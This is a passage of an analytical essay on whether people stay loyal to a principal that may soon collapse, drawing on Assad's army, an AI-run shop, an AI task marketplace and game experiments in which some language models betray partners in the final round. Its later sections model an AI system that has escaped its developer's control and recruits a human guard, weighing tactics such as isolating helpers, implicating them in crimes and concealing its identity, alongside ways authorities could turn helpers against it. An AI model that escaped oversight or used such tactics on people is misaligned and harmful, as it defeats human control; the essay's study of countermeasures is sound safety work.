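The Hoover essay lists Hafez al-Assad of Syria among the rulers who kept their supporters loyal by arranging for a family member to succeed them. His son Bashar took over, and was still in power when rebels began an offensive in the north-west on 27 November 2024 and quickly took Aleppo. On 4 December, according to Enab Baladi's *Al-Assad raises soldiers’ salaries by 50%* (2024), Assad decreed a 50% increase in soldiers' fixed salaries. His government fell four days later.

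Assad's 50% pay increase excluded reservists, according to AFP's *Syria's Assad orders 50% raise in career soldiers' pay* (2024), and also excluded men doing compulsory service, according to The New Arab's *Assad raises army salaries*.

The December raise was also worth little. Assad had already raised public pay by 50% in February, and before that civil servants earned about $20 to $40 a month, according to The Media Line's *Bashar Assad Orders 50% Wage Increase for Syrians*. If career soldiers earned about the same, the December decree promised them another $15 to $30 a month. For a soldier who thought the government had a one-in-ten chance of surviving each month, an extra $30 a month would have added a little over $3 to the value of staying.

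Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, told Reuters (*How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, 2024) that his outpost near Idlib should have had nine men but had three, because the others had bribed their officers to let them stay away. He changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked off. "When they saw one person flee, everyone started to toss their weapons and run," he said.

That is close to what Hoffmann and Vladimirov would call a worker run. But Khouli left a little under two weeks before Damascus fell. That was about a week before the decree, which would not have given him anything anyway.

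Mohammed el-Nadaf was in Homs on the night of 6 December, two days after the decree. In the BBC's *Inside a Syrian 'reconciliation centre' where Assad's soldiers give up their weapons*, he said that he and the men with him had no orders or information, so he took off his uniform and set out for his village. He may not have known about the pay rise.

The collapse can't show whether a pay rise keeps people from leaving when a ruler is about to fall, because Assad's was small, missed many of the men at the front, and came when the army was already retreating. He presumably ordered it because soldiers were leaving, so its timing doesn't suggest that it made things worse either.

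There are also many other explanations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists falling living standards, officers who stole soldiers' pay, bad food, and the shock of learning that Russia, Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah would not intervene as they had before. It adds that these don't fully explain why the senior command stopped trying to form new defensive lines. New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army* argues that a cyberattack on soldiers may have changed the course of the war.

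The Carnegie Endowment (2015) interviewed about 90 former Syrian military personnel in 2014 and 2015, when the army had survived despite many predictions that it would collapse. Most of the deserters were Arab Sunnis, like most of the rebels. Alawites, Assad's religious minority, had more to fear from a rebel victory and seem to have deserted less, which fits the idea that people with nowhere to go stay longest. Yet in 2024 even the best-trained loyalist units didn't fight for Damascus, or for the coastal region where many Alawites live.

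Low pay can't explain the difference by itself, because it had been a problem for years. The loss of the allies was new, and it affected every soldier at once by lowering the government's chance of survival. The rebels had also made leaving easier. On the day of the pay decree, they began accepting applications in Aleppo from defectors for temporary identity cards. A soldier who feared the rebels now had some reason to think he would be safer if he left before the end.

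## AI systems as paymasters and as players of games that end

Assad's soldiers knew whose survival their pay depended on, whereas people who take work from an AI system may not even know that one is involved. People already do such work at a shop in San Francisco and through a website called RentAHuman, but neither case has yet provided evidence of what workers do when the AI system looks likely to disappear. The evidence on how AI models themselves behave when a relationship is about to end comes from experiments in which they play repeated games.

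### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market sells books, candles, prints and games in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), the safety startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI manager named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

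Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone. A worker who heard that Luna would be switched off next week would have no reason to fear for the wages she had earned. She might still worry about her job, since an unprofitable shop may not outlast its lease, but that would depend on how long Andon Labs was willing to keep it open.

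Luna's first dismissal of a worker still depended heavily on people. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. The title of Perrigo's article (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, suggests a larger role for Claude than this account supports.

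Staff who knew this history would have had little to fear from arriving late. Seventeen late shifts before one dismissal would suggest about a one-in-17 chance of being fired for each. By the efficiency-wage rule, the job would then have to be worth 17 times as much to the worker as a late start to deter her. One worker is far too few to estimate q, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, also thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

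A principal with a poor memory may also forget a bonus it offered and so not pay it, however good its intentions. Forgetting therefore lowers the honouring probability h, just as dishonesty does. At Andon Market, people can remind Luna of what it agreed to.

### Tasks for hire on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. Requesters post paid tasks, called bounties, and workers apply for them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings public on 20 February. Requesters had posted 204 of them through the ordinary web page. Of the rest, 52 came from software that used a key to send instructions directly to the site, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

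The software channels therefore account for about a third of the listings, but AI systems may have posted more or less than that, because a person can write a script that uses a key and an AI system can operate a web page. Some accounts looked like AI agents. One called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, was posting parts of a larger job.

Workers have no reliable way to tell whether their principal is a program, so they can't estimate the chance that somebody will switch it off. In the site's data, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through the software channels.

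The worker is supposed to be protected by escrow, which the site releases when the task is complete. But somebody still has to accept her for the task and agree that she has finished.

One of the two researchers tried it by applying for a task to follow an Instagram page. He followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. He had done the work before he was hired, so escrow may never have covered it. Still, when a task takes only a few seconds, people may be tempted to do it before they are hired, and the requester then gets the work without paying.

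Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar think this is consistent with requesters who collect the work and then vanish. It would also happen if requesters gave up on a task, or found someone elsewhere, and closed the listing.

A single listing can have hundreds of places, and together the listings offered 12,049. They had attracted 50,953 applications, and requesters had filled 295 places, or about one for every 170 applications. The median payment was $25. If a worker values the time and trouble of a $25 task at $15, it is worth doing only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 60%.

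*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined what proof requesters ask of workers. The main sample consists of 779 tasks that were public on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. About 58% asked for written confirmation that the worker had done the job, 37% for a photograph, 31% for proof of identity and 27% for a video. In 24% of tasks, workers had to supply evidence from their own account on another service, and 19% involved repeated checks.

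These figures probably overstate the demand for proof, because the coding doesn't separate evidence from the task. If a requester wants a photograph of a shop front, the photograph is both the product and the proof. YeckehZaare studied only the listings, so the figures also can't show how often workers who supplied the evidence were paid.

By May, the site labelled more requesters as something other than human. In the sample, 72 listings had a requester labelled as an agent or bot, and 676 had one labelled as human. Three quarters of the agent-or-bot listings involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of the human ones. An AI system that can't visit a place might well require more evidence that somebody else has been there. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, so this explanation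 and the difference itself are hypotheses to test on new listings.

Most of these jobs are themselves close to a last period. In the February listings, 86.5% offered a fixed price rather than an hourly rate. A worker on such a job has no later rent to lose by cheating, so the requester withholds the fee until the worker proves she did the work. As with Lang's pension, the payer is then tempted to cheat instead.

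Staff at Andon Market can sue the company that backs their pay. On RentAHuman, the worker relies on a deposit and on the site's rules for releasing it. If the requester is an AI system and somebody switches it off before it approves her proof, the deposit may be safe but not reach her. Neither arrangement depends on an AI system keeping its word once it no longer needs the worker.

### When a model knows the odds

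The prisoner's dilemma is a rough way to study that kind of conduct. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments against ten hand-written strategies, such as copying the partner's last move. They told each model to score as many points as possible and, before every move, gave it the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after that round.

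Players who both cooperated earned 3 points each, and players who both betrayed earned 1 each. A player who betrayed a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got nothing. Betraying a partner who would then never cooperate again therefore gained 2 points at once and lost 2 in every later round, so cooperation could be the better choice only if the chance of another round was at least one half. The tournaments set that chance at 90%, 75% or 25%.

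| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 2% | 96% |

The percentages are shares of moves that were cooperative. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating where it should have according to the calculation. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when the future was nearly worthless, and in that tournament it was never the first to betray another player.

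This lowered GPT-4o mini's score only slightly. In the 75% tournament it averaged 2.17 points a move, against 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still disappeared by the third of five phases, because the rule for each new phase gave more copies to strategies with above-average scores and fewer to the rest, and exaggerated small differences.

The models also wrote a short explanation before each move. In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash referred to how long the match might last in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10. In the one sampled case where Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the length and still cooperated, it wrongly expected four rounds when the true average was 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move. That is plausible, but a single error is weak evidence, and a better test would be to alter the explanation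 and see whether the move changed.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used only small models, which their makers have since replaced. The difference between Google's models and OpenAI's also did not last.

### When a model knows the last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. In most of the games that measured cooperation, the prompt gave the number of rounds as ten, so a model could tell when it had reached the last one. Affonso reads earlier research as showing that people typically cooperate in 10–20% of last-round choices in such games, though the rate among Embrey and colleagues' experienced players was nearer 4%.

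| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in round nine, but in round ten Gemini's rate was 0% and Claude's was 57%. A partner who had watched the first nine rounds would have learned little about the tenth. Similarly, an employer's record of paying monthly wages could mislead a worker about whether it will pay a bonus due on the final day.

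All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed strategies, some of which betray by design. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 5% of rounds after its partner had betrayed it. A player that responds this way can't get near 100% against such opponents, so the 57% doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.6 was almost indifferent. The change from round nine to round ten is a better guide to how a model treats the end of the game, and it was almost zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

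Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, perhaps because of how Anthropic trains them, and notes that their explanations mention fairness even in the last round. He accepts that they may instead not be applying backward induction. If the models were told what they could gain by betraying their partner in the last round, their behaviour would depend on which account is right. The Gemini models behave more like the selfish player described by Kreps and colleagues, who builds a reputation and exploits it at the end.

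The exact percentages are uncertain for several reasons. The stronger models played each fixed strategy once per game. The supplement says in one place that some models played as few as seven ten-round games, but its tables imply 56 to 90, and only the larger numbers fit the percentages (57% for Claude Opus 4.6 is 41 games out of 72). With 72 independent games, the true rate could be from about 45% to 68%. This is still far above the human figure, and the gap between the Claude and Gemini models is too large to be chance.

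The figures also pool different kinds of game. One is a shared resource of 100 units that collapses, leaving everyone with nothing, if the players together take more than 70. With two players, taking 35 each is stable even in the last round, because a player who takes more destroys the resource. Players give up nothing by showing restraint there, so it isn't evidence of loyalty. The prisoner's dilemma games in the same pool are a better test of loyalty, since betrayal in the final round brings a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

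### When a model can't see the end

A high rate of cooperation in the last round means something different if the player didn't know it was the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 400 15-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the tournaments above, and let them exchange non-binding messages. The prompt showed the current round number but not the total.

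The first version of the paper, from March 2026, compared the results with the prediction of backward induction, but the corrected version withdraws the comparison. A model in round 15 could not know that there would be no round 16. If it thought the chance of another round was above one half, it could cooperate purely out of self-interest.

The correction also removes most of the apparent decline in cooperation. Among valid answers, cooperation was 94% in the first two rounds and still about 90% in rounds 11 to 15. In the uncorrected data it fell to 76% in the later rounds, which resembled the unravelling that theory predicts, but most of that fall came from empty answers that the software recorded as betrayals. The researchers had limited the length of each answer, and one model, Kimi K2, often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. This affected 78% of that model's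 moves.

We therefore can't infer from either the apparent decline or the steady 90% what these models would do in a round they knew to be final. The steady rate is like sales in the German bakeries before staff heard which shops would close, when they had no last day to react to.

Six of the seven models were also among Affonso's 25, and at least one of them, GPT-5 Mini, behaved very differently in the two experiments. It cooperated in about 6% of its choices in Affonso's games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't give its rate separately, but it must have been at least about 40% in their matches. GPT-5 Mini made about 18% of the valid moves, and the lowest average cooperation rate they report for any group of rounds is 89%, which would have been impossible with a lower rate from GPT-5 Mini even if the other models had always cooperated.

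The hidden ending may explain some of that gap, but so may the messages, the opponents, or the mixture of games in Affonso's figures. An experiment in which the same model played the same game, both with and without being told the number of rounds, would isolate the effect of knowing when the game ends.

Wording alone can greatly change a model's behavior. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a separate bluffing game in three ways without changing its payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 58% of the time under each description. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time when the instructions told a story about claims and challenges, and 65–67% when they gave a formal or bare description. Only the story version used the word "bluff", so the models may have been reacting to that word.

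### From a game to a promised wage

In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same moment, and each may betray out of fear that the other will. When an employer decides whether to pay a bonus, the worker has already done her part, so the employer risks only the money by paying. A model that betrays in the last round might therefore still pay the bonus. It might also find the bonus easier to withhold, because the worker can no longer retaliate within the game.

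The *trust game*, which Affonso also used, is closer to a bonus. One player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. His summary trust score, which runs from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, measures how readily a model trusts another player, but a worker would want to know how much the model gives back.

Instructions also affect how a model behaves. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to score as many points as possible, which gives a model little reason to honour anything in a final round. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, which could have a similar effect, though the company's contracts would prevent Luna from withholding wages. Another developer could tell an AI manager to keep every agreement it makes. In all of these games, only points were at stake, and in most of them the model played against another program.

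We also can't infer much about a developer's newer models from its older ones. Over several releases of its smaller models, OpenAI's cooperation rate in Affonso's data fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to under 2% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that runs Luna, cooperated in 59% of final rounds, up from 32% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

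## What to expect of people paid by an AI in doubt

Nobody has studied people who work for an AI system that acts against its overseers while its survival is in doubt. A company backs the wages of Andon Market's staff, and most workers on RentAHuman do one small task at a time. Predictions of how people would behave when working for such an AI system have to come from evidence on firms, rulers and laboratory games, and any of these predictions could fail because an AI system differs from the principals in those cases.

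Suppose the guard now works for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and runs on computers in a rented warehouse. She knows what it is. It pays her every month to keep people out, and it has promised her 1,000,000 if it becomes impossible to shut down. Its developer and the police are looking for it.

### What would have to survive

A firm is a legal person that still owes its debts when its managers and owners change. An AI system has no such status, so the guard can get her money only if the model, the file of numbers that determines how the system behaves, still exists somewhere. A copy must also be running, have a record of the promise, and control enough money.

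Each of these can fail without the others. The developer could delete its own file while a stolen one survives. A copy started afresh from the stolen file would have no record of the guard, much as Luna lost track of its attendance policy. A bank could freeze the account of a system that is otherwise running well.

If she puts the three chances at 90%, 70% and 60%, and they are unrelated, the chance that all three hold is about 38%. They are probably related, because one police raid could end all of them, so the figure could be as high as 60%. Either way, s can be much lower than the chance that the model still exists somewhere.

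A surviving copy might also not regard the debt as its own. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for paying AI systems to cooperate with people, distinguishes copies of a model that value money going to other copies as much as their own from copies that place no value on it. Copies could differ about debts in the same way. A copy of the first kind might treat the promise to the guard as binding, but one of the second kind would have no more reason to pay her than a stranger would.

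A newer model with different training would resemble a corporate raider who never made the old managers' promises. It would pay the guard only if it needed her or wanted other helpers to see that it pays. If it didn't pay, she would lose the money whether that counted as a failure of survival or of honesty.

### A million on victory

Suppose an AI system promises a guard 1,000,000 if it wins. She thinks it has a 5% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 10% chance of paying her, so the promise has an expected value of 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 5,000. If the authorities offer a guaranteed 50,000 to anyone who reports the system, she is on average 45,000 better off reporting it, leaving aside her wage and any risk of prosecution.

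The table shows what the promise is worth under other beliefs.

| Chance that the AI system wins | 10% chance that it pays | 50% chance that it pays | Certain to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 450,000 | 900,000 |

At a 5% chance of victory, even a perfectly honest AI system's promise is worth only as much as the reward. The AI could promise 10,000,000 instead, but it would then gain ten times as much by not paying, so the agent might believe it less.

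These figures are for a guard who cares only about her average payoff, but most people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. One example in *Risk-Averse AIs* is an agent that is only slightly cautious about small sums, and is indifferent between a certain 1,000 and a 50% chance of 2,001. A guard with the same attitude to risk would value the promise at about 3,200.

If her monthly wage is 1,000 more than her next best job would pay and the system has a 0.8 chance of lasting each month, her future rent adds about 3,800, even if she never doubts that the system will pay while it lasts. The total is still far below 50,000.

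She may also doubt that the authorities will pay, but their offer is worth more to her than the promise as long as she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will.

### Six predictions, ranked

The table ranks six predictions by how well the evidence from other principals supports them.

| Prediction | Best evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ask for cash on delivery | Russian factory workers avoiding a second round of late wages | Fairly good |
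| The most employable leave first | Swedish bankruptcies | Good for firms, uncertain here |
| The price of loyalty rises | The loyalty condition, and pay at firms at risk of distress | Moderate |
| Departures cluster when doubt becomes public | Theory of worker runs, Credit Suisse, Syria | Moderate to weak |
| Doubt about intentions matters even if the AI looks likely to win | Models of leaders and followers | Strong in theory, little tested |
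| People with no way back stay | A few collapsing regimes | Weak |

The demand for cash follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because money in hand doesn't depend on s or h. When the Russian workers learned that repayment would be worth only half of their wages, more of those who weren't yet owed anything quit. The fixed prices on RentAHuman are also consistent with a demand for cash, though small jobs usually have fixed prices anyway.

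An AI system that can't see the work will want proof before it pays, so the two sides could easily reach a standoff. They could avoid this by splitting the work. If a job worth 10,000 is done and paid for in ten equal parts, neither side ever has more than 1,000 at risk. For the guard, this means weekly or daily pay instead of monthly pay. But paying her sooner also removes one of her reasons to stay loyal, the unpaid wages she would lose by being disloyal.

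The second prediction rests on the best measurements, which come from Swedish bankruptcies, but the effect there was small and the workers had lawful jobs to go to. An AI system's most skilled helpers would probably have better offers than its couriers and more to lose from a conviction.

Pay could still persuade some of them to stay. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between people and an AI system that depends on something people supply. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. By the same reasoning, a guard whom the system can replace cheaply earns little more than she could elsewhere. The only technician who can keep its computers running can demand much more, and she may stay if she gets it in cash.

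Under the loyalty condition, the less likely a principal is to survive, the more it has to pay to outweigh a given bribe. American firms at risk of distress do pay more, which is consistent with this but may have other causes. The AI system may also run out of money. Its agents would then ask for more pay, not get it, and become easier to bribe, but its payment records would show no increase.

Departures should cluster when everyone learns bad news at once, such as a raid on another warehouse or a frozen account. This prediction rests on a theory and some cases that have several other possible causes. Those cases also involve bankers and soldiers, who could see their colleagues leave, whereas people who work for an AI system may never have met.

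An AI system could keep its helpers apart because helpers who can't talk to each other are less likely to run, but by Myerson's argument they also have less reason to expect payment.

The fifth prediction is that doubt about an AI's intentions should weaken people's loyalty to it even when it is likely to win. In Mohseni's model, an AI system that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to protect its own output. If it could produce 80% of its output without them, it would give all people together at most 20% of the resources. If it could produce everything alone, it would give them nothing, unless a conflict with them would still cause it losses. This result depends only on how much the system still needs people, not on how capable it is.

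An AI system that has won might pay, since a million may be very little to it. Mohseni replies to a similar argument that growth makes people cheap to satisfy but gives an AI system no reason to satisfy them if it doesn't care about them. That seems right for a system with no other reason to pay, but some AI systems might value keeping promises for its own sake. In the games described earlier, some models cooperated in the last round and others almost never did.

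It is also unclear whether the guard would think this far ahead, since people in experiments trusted unenforceable bonuses more than theory predicts. The theory is therefore better at showing which doubts would be justified than at predicting her actual doubts.

The main evidence for the last prediction, that people stay when they can't safely leave, comes from Gaddafi's followers and the Syrian Alawites. The Alawites seem to have deserted less than others until 2024, and then mostly didn't fight. An AI system could put a new helper in the same position by having them do something illegal and keeping the evidence. The authorities could undo much of this by offering amnesty, so whether helpers stay may depend more on the authorities than on the AI system.

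### Objections

An AI system might not need loyalty if it divided its plan into single tasks and paid for each one on completion. The Blaze's opinion column *AI bots are hiring humans now* describes such work as a transaction managed by software, in which labour is no longer a relationship. If workers expect nothing beyond today's fee, doubt about the AI's survival doesn't weaken their incentive to do the work.

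AI systems can split work into small tasks and pay for each on completion, which is the best reason to think that the last-period problem will matter less for them than for firms or rulers. But a courier who has delivered a package can still tell the police about it next week, so the system depends on his silence after it has paid him. If 200 people each do one task, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them reports is about 87%. Some work also can't be split up this way, such as guarding a gate, where the system needs someone who will keep refusing bribes from one day to the next.

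Workers may also not know whether a person or an AI system is paying them, as on RentAHuman. Someone who thinks she works for an ordinary company won't react to news that the police are closing in on an AI system. She would judge the requester by whether it has paid her so far.

Concealment has drawbacks for the AI system, though. It can't offer a bonus on victory without saying whose victory. When the truth comes out, all of its workers learn at once that their principal may be about to disappear. People who didn't know whom they were helping are also less likely to be punished, so they can leave more easily than the guard can.

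The objection that an AI system expected to win would gain followers is largely right. If the system has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of paying if it wins, its promise is worth 90,000, and the guard no longer gains by reporting. She may also fear that a victorious system would punish her for reporting. If she would pay 100,000 to avoid that punishment, a 90% chance of the system winning gives her an expected loss of 40,000 from reporting, even after the 50,000 reward.

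But h may not stay at 10%, because the system needs a guard less as it comes closer to winning. If h falls to 1% when the chance of victory reaches 90%, the promise is worth 9,000, down from 50,000 at even odds and an h of 10%. How h changes with the chance of victory is a guess. If h falls more slowly than the chance of victory rises, the system will attract helpers as it succeeds. Fear could keep people obedient even if they expect to be paid nothing.

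Finally, some people would serve an AI system because they believe in its aims or are afraid of it. The calculations are of little use in predicting what they would do. In the experiment with 400 repeated games, many players went on cooperating whatever the last period offered, but little was at stake. It is unknown whether a similar share of people would remain loyal to an AI system at the risk of prison. A system that recruited only believers would have fewer people to choose from and might, like the dictators in Egorov and Sonin's model, give up competence to get loyalty.

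### Paying people to come forward

So far the guard has been able to report without being punished for having helped. Suppose instead that she would pay 100,000 to avoid a conviction, and that she has a 50% chance of being convicted if she stays silent and the AI system loses. If the chance that it loses is 95%, silence costs her 47,500 on average. The promise is worth only 5,000 to her, so staying silent is worth minus 42,500 overall.

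If the authorities offer the 50,000 reward but would still prosecute her, which costs her 100,000, reporting leaves her with a net loss of 50,000. That is worse than staying silent, so she doesn't report. If they offer amnesty and no reward, she ends up at zero, which is better than staying silent, so she reports. In this example, a reward without amnesty would have to exceed 57,500 to get her to report.

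Competition authorities already make such offers. A *cartel* is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, and usually only its members can prove that it exists. Leniency programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for the first firm or first few firms to confess.

It is hard to tell how well leniency programs work, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. A rise in confessions might mean that more cartels are being caught, or that more are forming because penalties have become lighter. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that an authority could use leniency to win many convictions while weakening deterrence.

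Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, avoided part of this problem by modelling how the number of discoveries should change if leniency works, then comparing the model with 20 years of American cases. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. A similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its programme in 1996.

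In a laboratory, researchers can see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), pairs of people acted as competing firms and chose prices from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But a player who agreed on 9 and then charged 7 earned 296, while the partner, still charging 9, earned 20. Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. Depending on the version, they then faced no law, fines, fines with leniency for the first to report, or fines with a reward for reporting.

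Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because players used reports to punish partners who had cheated. Leniency reduced the number further, but the remaining cartels were more stable than those formed without a law, so average prices were no lower than with no law. With rewards, prices fell to the competitive level. Some pairs still formed cartels, but mainly because one player meant to report the other and collect the reward.

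For an AI system, a helper who takes the job in order to report it is a serious danger, and a well-publicised reward would give the AI reason to suspect every recruit. This may be a reward's most useful effect, because it makes hiring harder before anyone has reported anything. An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which players met only once, found that rewards deterred cartels no more than leniency did. The guard's case is more like the repeated game, but hiring a series of one-off couriers is closer to their experiment.

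Rewards for reporting can also attract people who help an AI system so that they can report it later. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which considers leniency for AI systems that collude with each other, points out that the systems might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. A person could similarly help an AI system for six months, do real damage, and then claim 50,000. The authorities could reduce this temptation by deducting whatever the system had paid her and giving less to people who report after the damage is done.

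They would also have to decide whether to pardon the worst offenders. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Who Cheats on a Cartel Agreement?* (2015), the first firm to report tends to be the cartel's leader in the United States and a repeat offender in the European Union. Excluding leaders from amnesty might therefore shut out the people most likely to use it. When Bigoni and colleagues excluded ringleaders, leniency deterred as many cartels as before but prices rose, a result they call very preliminary.

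Offering leniency only to the first person who comes forward makes people hurry to report. But if an AI system has dozens of helpers, the others can no longer get leniency once one has reported, so they may keep helping it. A smaller concession for those who report later would avoid this, though it would also weaken the reason to be first.

The comparison with cartels has limits. A firm that confesses stays in business, and its rivals may pay fines, whereas the guard loses her job and possibly the protection of a violent employer. But she doesn't need to understand what she was part of to help investigators, since an address, a payment record and some messages would give them something to check.

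### When people make the promise

AI safety researchers have considered the same problem with people as the principal and an AI system as the agent. They ask whether people could pay an AI that has developed unwanted goals to admit it, or to do useful safety work, instead of trying to escape. The AI has to judge whether people will still be in charge when payment is due and whether they will keep their word.

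*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to prefer small, likely gains to large, unlikely ones, and then paying them. Its main example is a system that thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of paying what they promised. If the system is very cautious, a promise worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it cares only about its average gain, it would want about 98% of the universe's resources, an offer it probably wouldn't believe.

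The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that such training would work on capable systems. But the reasoning about credibility also applies to the guard. People can learn to trust small payments that a principal makes repeatedly, but they have no record by which to judge a promise of one huge payment after victory. An AI system with doubtful prospects would therefore do better to pay the guard 500 every week than to promise her a million.

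An AI system has a particular reason to distrust people, because its developers control almost everything it sees and could invent the whole offer. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore suggests public commitments, channels reserved for genuine offers, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Other proposals would have such a trust hold the payment until people can judge whether the AI system kept its side of the bargain. Like other forms of escrow, this would still require somebody to judge the agent's conduct.

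Unlike a company, an AI system in hiding can't sign a contract with a trust or publish one without helping the people who are looking for it, and no court would enforce its promise to the guard. Its one advantage over the company is that it can't control everything she sees, so she can check whether last week's payment arrived in her bank account.

The two problems meet when an early AI system has to choose between helping people and helping a more powerful successor. Like the guard, it hopes that a future winner will reward it, but it can't negotiate as the guard can, because the successor may not exist yet. Supporters of deals see this as an advantage for people, who can make an offer now.

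Some critics expect the early system to side with the successor anyway, because people coordinate badly and often break promises. But if AI systems could be relied on to reward those who helped them to power, people could make deals with them too, and the conflict might never arise. Mohseni answers that contracts and property rights hold only while trade is worth more to the AI system than breaking the agreement, and that the gains from trade disappear once it no longer needs people. On that view, the critics are wrong to expect the successor to reward its helpers, whether they are AI systems or guards.

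Mohseni also argues that any device meant to bind an AI system later should be built while people can still stop the system, because an agreement made later would reflect its greater power. The guard has the same reason to get her million into escrow before the system wins, while it still needs the gate shut.

Fake offers could help or harm the authorities. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that an AI system is harder for outsiders to bribe because it must suspect that their offer is a test. If police posed as AI systems hiring guards, people approached by real AI systems would suspect a test too. But if the police once lured in a helper with a false promise of amnesty, the next guard would have good reason to value the authorities' 50,000 no more highly than the AI system's million.
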